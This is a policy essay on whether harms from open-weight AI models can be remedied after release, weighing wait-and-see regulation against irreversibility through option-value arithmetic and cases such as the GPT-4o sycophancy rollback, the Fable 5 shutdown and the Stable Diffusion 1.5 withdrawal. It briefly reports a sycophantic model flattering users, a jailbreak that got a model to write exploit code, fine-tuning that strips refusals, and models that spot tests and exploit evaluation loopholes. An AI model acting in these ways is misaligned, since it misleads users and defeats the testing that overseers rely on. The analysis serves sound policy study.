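# Can the harms of open-weight AI models be remedied after release?

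## Open weights and the policy of waiting for evidence

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a long list of numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers are good enough, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. According to a footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (June 2026), the weights and the architecture, which is the design that determines how the numbers combine, make up the entire working model. Anyone who has both, and computers powerful enough to run them, can use the model without further help from the company that trained it.

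Developers give people access to models in two main ways. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or of an approved host, such as Amazon's cloud service, and people use it over the internet without ever seeing the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers keep back the training data and training code. The paper, written by a group from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also stresses that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can make the model closed again afterwards.

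People have good reasons to want a model's weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, which hosted services rarely allow. A small company can build on a strong model without paying to train one.

Much of this depends on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. Companies fine-tune their own models before release, for instance on ideal answers that people have written. Once the weights are public, anyone else can fine-tune them too. The result is a derivative, a term that covers any modified, compressed or merged version of a published model, and its maker can publish it in turn. Most derivatives are ordinary and helpful, such as a version that works in a neglected language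 or one small enough to run on a laptop.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, such as a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Filters that sit outside the model and screen requests are even easier to defeat, because a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out.

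### The case for waiting

A wait-and-see policy, also called evidence-triggered regulation, imposes restrictions only after evidence of harm or danger appears. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the fullest official statement of this approach for open weights in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting the publication of weights, but also did not show that restrictions would never be justified. NTIA's *Recommendations* therefore advised the federal government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crosses its threshold. For each risk, officials would keep a list of warning signs and a set of possible responses.

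Waiting is attractive because early rules rest on guesses about which features of a technology will matter. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI described the models that deserved attention partly by size, with a threshold of "tens of billions" of parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Within months, Meta released Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion parameters and did better on a number of tests than the company's older Llama 2 70B, which has about seventy billion. A ban based on that threshold would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. NTIA used the example to argue for better measures of capability.

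Mistaken rules also do harm. The hospital and the small company lose a tool they could have used, even though the harm the rule was meant to prevent might never have happened. Researchers lose too, and because people learn what open models can do partly by studying them, a ban imposed for lack of evidence would make that evidence harder to get. Some dangers may also be better addressed by other means. NTIA suggested that if a model helps someone make a dangerous object, the right response might be to control the physical materials.

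Waiting for evidence also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The severity of the dilemma depends a lot on what counts as evidence. If only harm that has already happened to people counts, a wait-and-see policy will always be late, but few of its serious advocates define evidence that narrowly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats prediction, modelling and comparison with historical cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) goes further for security risks and argues that demonstrated capabilities, more than widespread deployment, should prompt policy action.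 On that view, a convincing laboratory result could be enough, although whether a new ability helps attackers in practice still depends on obstacles outside the laboratory.

NTIA had a similar idea. Closed models have usually reached new abilities first, with open-weight models some months behind, so officials can watch the closed ones for signs of what is coming. The agency called this interval the "policymaking runway". But NTIA also wrote that restrictions on open weights can be most effective only before a capability is out, and it conceded that without better research and monitoring, the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after models with that capability already exist, closed or open. The interval leaves time to act only if the first such model is closed.

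### What a developer can undo

With a closed model, acting late is often forgivable, because the developer controls every copy that the public uses. The developer can patch the model by retraining it, adding a filter or changing the instructions it receives with each conversation, or it can revert to an earlier version. It can also watch for patterns of abuse, suspend the accounts responsible and, as a last resort, shut the model down. A regulator who wants any of this done needs to contact only one company.

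A small failure at OpenAI shows how this works. On 24 April 2025 the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts, which is a hazard in a product that people consult about their mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

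By Sunday the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which also explains why testing missed the fault. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The decisive evidence came from the public after release, and the company acted on it within days, which makes this close to an ideal example of wait-and-see.

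Casper and colleagues compare the episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That release could not be reversed. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a fault as bad as GPT-4o's, OpenAI could have taken down its own files or published a corrected version, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had. Taking a model off a download site only withdraws it, whereas a recall would end all use of the model, including existing copies. NTIA also notes that developers cannot rescind access to weights they have published.

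A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Careful users probably will, but someone who values the old version because of its flaw will not.

The developer of an open-weight model is also less able to notice problems. OpenAI caught the GPT-4o fault because it could watch how people used the model, and nobody can do that for a model running on thousands of private machines. Openness partly compensates for this, because outside researchers can examine the weights directly and may find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. But they cannot see who is misusing the model, or how often.

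### The shutdown of June 2026

Just over a year later, a government forced a far more drastic demonstration of control over a closed model. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small number of trusted partners who defend software against attack. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before it could provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody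 that night.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had induced Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic thought the reaction disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. Because no copies were in private hands, users lost all access to the models.

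On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

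The case is strong evidence that a closed model can be stopped quickly, but a much weaker example of good regulation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, every model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But if it is right, the directive shut off a service used by hundreds of millions of people because of an ability that was still available in a model anyone could download.

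The legal basis was also shaky. The letter took a rule about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries and applied it to foreigners in general, and it is doubtful whether sending someone a model's answer counts as exporting the model at all. A lawsuit had been filed by 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler defended the directive as based on the government's own assessment of the risk, while committee members complained that policy was being made by private letter.

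Some observers suspected that the directive came from a grudge, because in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others replied that a company which advertises its product as dangerous should expect a government to believe it. Kahn (2026) reports both views in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, and the public record does not settle the matter. Whatever the motive, a power to stop a dangerous model in one evening can also be used to stop a harmless one, or one whose maker has fallen out of favour. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but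 under a statute with a fair and open procedure.

The day after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the market's reply, but the directive can have affected only the timing and the sales pitch, since nobody trains a model overnight. The evidence that demand changed looks stronger. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, wrote that even American businesses were talking much more about open models as a fallback. For a firm that fears losing a vital tool because of a letter from Washington, a model that nobody can recall is the safer choice, but the inability to recall it also troubles regulators.

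Can a policy of waiting for evidence still work for a model that nobody can recall? Decision-makers in government and at developers first need to know when irreversibility is a good reason to act early, and what withdrawing a model achieves if it falls short of a recall. They then need to work out how to test a model that strangers will modify, and how much risk its release adds to what people can already do. Only then can they judge whether to hold the weights back for a time, and what can still be done after release through hosting sites and cloud providers, bans on possession or use, or defences that improve quickly enough. Which rules are worth having before release depends on the answers.

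## The argument from irreversibility and when it holds

Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, put it. Their report, for a Brussels think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, warns that people may learn that a model is dangerous only after its release and misuse, so that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a costly mistake. Written out in steps, the argument is short:

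1. A wait-and-see policy works only if action taken after the evidence appears can still prevent most of the harm.
2. Nobody can recall the weights of a published model.
3. So action taken after release cannot prevent most of the harm that a dangerous open-weight model would do.
4. So for open-weight models, the decision about restrictions has to come before release.

This argument is roughly right, but the fact that nobody can recall the weights does not by itself show that nobody can prevent most of the harm. A government that cannot delete a model may still be able to get people to fix the software that the model is used to attack. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only timing, so a developer can accept every step of the argument, think hard before release, and still publish.

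The argument rests mostly on an asymmetry between waiting and publishing. If a developer keeps a new model closed for three months and finds nothing alarming, it can then publish the weights, and the world has lost three months of use. If it publishes today and finds something alarming in three months, it cannot take the weights back. Tse and colleagues advise that when a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the response has to shift to hosting sites, firms that build on the model and society's own defences. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on who might misuse such models, concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release matter more.

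### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists worked out the logic of this asymmetry in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower a project's expected net benefit and so justify some restriction on it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He argued that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, because they leave out the value of being able to decide later with better information. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea of the same name.

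*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost–benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner can either keep or clear for farming. The owner knows what crops will earn but won't know until the next period what the forest is worth, since its plants may or may not contain valuable genetic information. If the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it yields 320 in total, while clearing it at that point yields 140. If it does not, keeping it yields only 60, and clearing it still yields 140. An owner who waits therefore ends up with 320 or 140, whereas one who commits today to keeping the forest for ever ends up with 320 or 60. Clearing at once beats preserving for ever on average, so a conventional study would recommend clearing, even though waiting beats both.

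Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let A and B be the future payoffs of developing and of preserving, neither of them known today, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. Then:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is the average result for someone who learns the payoffs before choosing the better course. The second is the result for someone who must choose now, knowing only the average payoffs. The difference is never negative, because a person with extra information can always ignore it. Even a decision-maker who cares only about averages, not risk, should therefore give up something to keep the choice open. But the information has this value only to someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step. An owner who has already cleared the forest cannot act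 on anything they learn next year about what it contained.

Publishing weights is like clearing the forest, and keeping a model closed is like preserving it. On this analogy, both sides of the debate recommend waiting for information. The NTIA's policy is to wait before restricting open weights, while the economists advise waiting before taking a step that can't be reversed. The two recommendations hardly conflict for a closed model, because the developer can put it into use and still withdraw it. With open weights, a regulator has to choose between them, because the weights must be either published or withheld while the evidence comes in.

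Delay is not always worthwhile, though. The OECD chapter requires all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and a real chance of learning something. Waiting three months is a waste of time if the developer will know no more at the end than it knows today.

### A condition for holding the weights back

Suppose a developer can either publish a finished model's weights today or hold them for a fixed period while testers study the model. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, and H the added harm it would do after evidence of the danger appears if nobody responded. Measures such as software patches, takedowns and prosecutions prevent a share r of that harm. If the developer publishes today, the expected remaining harm is p × (1 − r) × H.

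Holding the weights costs D, mostly in benefits that users go without. If the model is dangerous, there is a chance q that waiting reveals it, in which case the developer keeps the weights back. Otherwise the developer finds nothing and publishes, with the same consequences as before. The expected total is then D + (1 − q) × p × (1 − r) × H. Comparing the two totals, holding the weights back is better when

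q × p × (1 − r) × H > D

The left side is the harm that the delay can be expected to avert, a simple case of option value. It is a product, so the case for waiting fails if any one of its terms is close to zero.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and H is 1,000 in some unit. Waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the danger and causes a loss of 10 in the same unit. If the model is closed, the developer can patch it or switch it off, so suppose r is 0.95. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1.25, well below 10, and the developer should release the model and watch what happens. If the weights are open and later measures can prevent only a fifth of the harm, r is 0.2. The left side is then 20, twice the loss from waiting, and the developer should hold the weights back. Releasing and waiting are equally good at r = 0.6.

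These numbers are invented, and later sections give the available evidence on each term. But the example shows how a reasonable person could favour wait-and-see for closed models and reject it for open ones without thinking open models are more capable or more likely to be dangerous. With these figures, a regulator only needs to find out whether r is above or below 0.6.

By the same calculation, H, the severity of the danger, would have to exceed 8,000 for a delay to be worthwhile with the closed model, but only 500 with the open one. Tse and colleagues reach a similar position by different reasoning. They recommend setting risk thresholds at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more kinds of people can modify open-weight models and will run them in more kinds of places.

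### What the condition takes for granted

The derivation assumes that a developer who discovers a danger will act on it. A company with impatient investors, or with a rival about to publish, might explain the finding away. If developers withheld the weights after only half of such discoveries, the left side for the open model would fall from 20 to 10, and the delay would no longer be clearly worthwhile. H must also include only the harm that the model adds, since withholding it achieves little if people can do the same damage with another one.

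The sum leaves out harm done before any evidence appears. A delay that reveals the danger would prevent that harm too, so leaving it out favours early release. Suppose the dangerous model in the example would do 400 units of harm before anyone noticed. If the model is closed, the developer's later measures fail to prevent another 50 units, so the delay averts an expected 0.5 × 0.05 × 450 = 11.25 units, enough to make even the closed model worth holding back. Being able to switch off a model works well against harm that builds up slowly but does little about a single sudden attack.

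The value of q deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A supporter of wait-and-see can fairly object that people discover many faults in a technology only by using it, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. Withholding the weights may therefore also keep people from finding those faults. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which a firm can scale a technology up but never down. People learn about its dangers partly as its use grows and partly as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The policy with the best worst-case result limits how far the firm can scale up in each period, which preserves the option of halting later. The regulator adjusts the limit as information arrives.

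That result fits a product whose use can grow gradually, but a single upload of a model's weights makes it available to everybody. Any gradual expansion has to come earlier, while the developer still controls access and can admit more users in stages. Hosted use will reveal some dangers, but it will reveal much less about what strangers could do by fine-tuning the model on their own machines.

Laboratory testing fills part of the gap, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that testing models reliably before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. In the worked example, delaying the open model is no longer worthwhile once q falls below 25%, so a delay in which testers do little has mostly drawbacks.

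### Restrictions can be hard to undo too

In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2010) distinguishes two useful meanings of "irreversible" from a broader, less useful one. The useful meanings are the loss of flexibility that option value measures and the loss of something unique that no substitute can replace. In the broader sense, any loss is irreversible because time only runs forward. A clinic that goes without a useful model for three months, for example, never gets those months back. On that reading, the argument from irreversibility would count against every policy, including doing nothing.

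Restrictions can also reduce flexibility. A temporary hold may become permanent once an agency has staff to run it and large companies have paid to comply with it. Small developers that go out of business during the hold do not reopen when it ends, and by then their customers may depend on a provider of closed models.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes such losses in a model of release policy. It compares four options: keeping access under the developer's control, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with very few. Release carries a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights, but the model weighs that loss alongside the benefits of access, everyday misuse and the work of defenders. Controlled access can also carry a one-time loss, for instance if attackers break into the provider, politicians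 gain control of it, or a failure there disrupts everyone who relies on it.

Commey ran the model on 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of cases where the possible loss from it was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% where that loss was in the highest quarter. Raising the assumed benefits of openness had a larger effect, reducing the share from 31.5% to 6.5%. These percentages depend on Commey's chosen inputs and are not real-world probabilities. The overall share for controlled access was 7.7% when Commey narrowed the range of every input and 32.3% when Commey widened them. The exercise is still a good reason to count irreversible losses from controlled access as well as from open release.

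The earlier condition can account for some of this. It assumed that testers never judge a harmless model to be dangerous. Suppose instead that they misjudge 2% of harmless models, and that withholding a harmless model permanently causes a loss of 200 units. The expected extra loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × 200 = 3.8, which raises the loss due to the hold from 10 to 13.8. Holding the open model back is still worthwhile, but it would not be if testers misjudged slightly more than 5% of harmless models.

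People have used option value to argue against regulation before. According to the OECD chapter, a common argument for postponing action on climate change is that the science is improving quickly, so governments should avoid sinking money into controls they might not need. The chapter responds by weighing two irreversible losses together, the money spent on controls and the warming that continues during the delay. Economists who have done this for pollution have found no simple rule that always favours caution or always favours delaying regulation.

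For open weights, a restriction is usually easier to reverse than a release. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, and a hold that expires unless officials renew it is even easier to end. Some of the damage, such as bankrupt firms and lost research, would outlast the rule, but developers could publish again the day after it ended. A published model can't be recalled, so a short hold has an advantage over immediate release. A long or vaguely defined hold gradually loses that advantage.

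### Small harms and repairable harms

Developers make irreversible releases all the time, and mostly the irreversibility does not matter. A small model that translates recipes cannot be recalled, but there will be no need to recall it. Irreversibility makes a serious danger worse, but it is not a reason to delay a release when the danger is trivial. In the worked example, even if later measures could prevent no harm at all (r = 0), the hold would be worthwhile only if H exceeded 400.

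Evidence from environmental economics supports this. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest. But the effect was considerably less important than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world. There are few studies of this kind, and findings about forests may not apply to AI models. Even so, I expect a regulator would gain more from a decent estimate of H than from a more refined theory of irreversibility.

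The original argument's other weak point is that it treats "cannot recall" as if it meant "cannot remedy". Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or when anything that can be done is not enough. Irreparability in this sense is a property of the loss, not of the tool that caused it. If a published model helps attackers exploit a flaw in an accounting program, the model will stay in circulation forever, but attackers can no longer use it to exploit that flaw once users install a patch.

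Other harms are much harder to repair. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Amodei sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in how people see open ones. But he opposes banning open-weight models as a category, and proposes testing models before release to determine whether each one adds risk.

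A model can therefore have a different r for each danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it enables cyberattacks causing 500 units of harm, of which later measures can prevent 80%, and a 1% chance that it enables a biological attack causing 5,000 units, of which they can prevent 10%. With q at 50% for both, a hold averts an expected 5 units of cyber harm and 22.5 units of biological harm. The biological attack is less likely but accounts for most of the harm averted, partly because it is larger and partly because it is so hard to remedy. An average r for open-weight models would hide this difference.

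### How much evidence should it take to stop a release?

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, grants in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting a release, and that publication could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over a catastrophically dangerous model. He would still require "extraordinary evidence" to block a release. A government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic, he means mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud or product failure.

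As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed that line, but thought one eventually would. Until then, Buytaert argued, publication should be the default, with obligations on whoever controls each later choice. Developers would answer for testing, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what a system may do, and users for deliberate misuse. Özcan and colleagues would reverse that default and open advanced models only when credible evidence shows that people can manage the risks.

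Specifying how long the restriction lasts resolves part of this disagreement. In the worked example, a temporary hold on the open model is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 2.5%. A permanent block is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 20%, because the public loses the model's whole value if it was harmless. This calculation uses the same value of 200 as before and leaves out any good that a dangerous model would also have done. So Buytaert's demanding standard makes sense for an indefinite block but is too strict for a pause of a few weeks. Buytaert's question about whether a block would achieve anything applies to both. If a developer abroad is about to publish an equivalent model, even a well-run pause may prevent very little.

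A demand for clear evidence also runs into the evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this dilemma to AI abilities changing quickly while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. The problem is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, which tends to be where a model has new abilities. With open weights, officials cannot count on correcting their mistakes after release.

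In that position, requiring extraordinary evidence before any delay means the model will be published whether or not it is dangerous. Requiring proof of safety would block even a safe model, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help anyone do something terrible. A short hold is better than either rule if testers can use the time to learn something that would change the decision. If they cannot, the hold is effectively a ban, and Buytaert is right to ask for much stronger evidence.

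## What withdrawing a published model achieves

The case for holding weights back depends heavily on r, the share of later harm that measures taken after release can prevent. Withdrawal is the obvious first measure, since a developer can delete a download page in minutes without anyone's permission. Its sensible advocates want to make a model less available and do not expect to recall every copy. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who had studied an image generator's links to child abuse imagery, suggested that legitimate sites stop offering it. The aim, as PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* put it, was to make the model disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet". How close a withdrawal comes to that depends on how widely the weights have already spread.

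### Where the copies go

Published weights can spread widely within days. Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026. By 2 September, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Hugging Face had recorded 94,403 downloads of it and 441,348 of a smaller version, Flash. Other people had already published compressed versions of the main model, and one set of these had 74,544 downloads. These counts overstate the number of people who downloaded the models, because they include repeat and automated downloads. Still, if Z.ai had discovered a serious danger on 2 September and deleted its pages, tens of thousands of copies held by others would probably have remained.

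Compression means storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the file several times smaller but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The person who does it often has no connection to the original developer or to whoever modified the model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) looked at text models whose trained refusals somebody had removed. It found 3,471 of them on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 per modified model. The counts are approximate, because a language model sorted the results and no human checked its accuracy.

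Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, so the supply seems vulnerable to the loss of a few accounts. One of the three, which had made 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that other copies of that account's models remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

Withdrawing a model can achieve the most in the first hours, when few people have the file. Later, it still stops new downloads from the original page and breaks any program or tutorial that points there. A hosting site can also search for exact duplicates, because identical files have the same digital fingerprint. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the fingerprint, so the site needs another way to recognise those versions. Copies on file-sharing networks are even harder to remove, because users send pieces of the file directly to each other and there is no central server to clear.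 Withdrawal does not affect copies already saved on private disks.

### LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers whom it approved one by one. In early March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that the model was soon available through several torrents, which are files used to download data from a file-sharing network. The full model was online within days of its limited release, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), Senator Josh Hawley's announcement of a letter that the two senators had sent to Meta.

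In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a project for downloading LLaMA. GitHub applied the request to the project's whole network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of the original. But GitHub had no control over the torrents, and anyone who had already downloaded the weights kept them.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator that Thiel had in mind, was a much more popular model. The company Runway created it in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Its training data came from a collection in which the Stanford researchers later found hundreds of pieces of child sexual abuse material. In late August 2024 the model disappeared from its main page on Hugging Face, shortly after two AI safety experts had asked the site why it was still there. According to their account in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for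 Making Child Porn?* (2024), Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which did not reply.

In the month before Runway took down its Stable Diffusion v1.5 page on Hugging Face, people downloaded the model from that page more than 6 million times. On the day the page disappeared, Civitai, another large hosting site, still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives. By 7 September, an unofficial copy was available on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org offers a file identical to the one Runway removed on a separate archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and says it preserves the model for purposes such as testing old software.

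Hugging Face's page for the unofficial copy of *SD v1.5* showed 3.77 million downloads over the previous month in April 2025, and 2.36 million by November. The November figure is about 60% below the original's 6 million fifteen months earlier. Some of the fall may be due to the withdrawal, because people who found a dead link gave up or went to a different copy. But the figure kept falling long after the replacement page was established, which suggests that many users had moved on to better models. Either way, the withdrawal did not confine the model to obscure parts of the internet, since people were still downloading it millions of times a month from a leading public site.

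### When hosting sites remove models themselves

A hosting site can remove what other people have uploaded, including derivatives the original developer doesn't know about. The largest test of this so far came in May 2025, when Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models designed to depict real people. These were mostly small add-ons that teach an image generator one person's face, and many users used them to make sexual images without that person's consent. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and flagged 33,804, about 15%, as made to imitate a real person.

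Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models. It had given the uploaders notice, and volunteers used the time to save as many as they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under names that would not have come up in an ordinary search. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), some of the models stayed up on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

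About one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face when 404 Media looked, although volunteers were still re-uploading them and other copies may have existed elsewhere. Opponents of banning such models see this as proof that deletion is futile, but the other nine in ten had not reappeared there. Deletion could matter a great deal to a little-known woman, because a model of her may have only a handful of users, whereas a model of a film star will have many admirers who keep copies.

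In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied a broader group of image models, those whose makers advertise them for purposes that at least one major hosting site bans or restricts. They found 23,947 across eight sites, counting each version and copy separately. Most were for sexual content, much of it legal in many countries, and over a third were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property. Hosting sites had copied about 41% of the models from other sites, often just to enlarge their collections. On 23 April 2025, a few weeks before the ban on real people, Civitai tightened its general content rules. The next day, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules.

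About 12% of all the models in the study had been banned from the site that first hosted them but were still available. This is not the survival rate of banned models, because the total includes models that were never banned and omits those that vanished completely, which the study could not count. Wang and colleagues also found that much of the archive depended on files stored at Hugging Face by only 424 accounts, so a determined hosting company could do more than the sites have done so far.

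### The harm that modified image models do

The clearest documented harm from modified open-weight models is child sexual abuse imagery. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of this kind. Some offenders adapt the models using photographs of real abuse, which victimises the same children again, as *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) points out. That report is by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed.

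The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category in British law. The true totals are certainly higher, because these figures count only what the analysts found.

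The IWF does not record which model produced an image, so its figures cannot show what the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 achieved. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the videos leaves roughly 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. Analysts believe that some offenders switched from still images to video when developers released several open video models in 2025, although the totals also depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports. If the analysts are right, the new models, which cannot be recalled either, may have changed offenders' behaviour more than the removal of the old one did.

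### Derivatives lose their conditions of use

Many developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or harassment. When someone fine-tunes the model, most of its abilities carry over automatically because they are in the weights, but the licence conditions are in a separate text that the next publisher has to repeat.

People who publish modified versions of a model often do not keep the original's ethical restrictions visible. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2.14 million model repositories that were on Hugging Face in October 2025. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions, checking at each step whether the restrictions were still publicly visible. The share of descendants that still showed them halved every 1.31 steps. At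 that rate, only about a fifth would still show them after three steps, for instance after one person fine-tunes a model, a second merges the result with another model and a third compresses it.

The researchers also asked whether an outsider could tell from public records which conditions applied to a descendant. This was possible for 38% of models after one step, but for only 9% after seven. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because from there on, the records contain too little evidence for at least 80% of descendants. The original conditions may still be legally binding, but a company that wants to obey them has no practical way to find out what they are. A warning about a withdrawn model could easily get lost in the same way.

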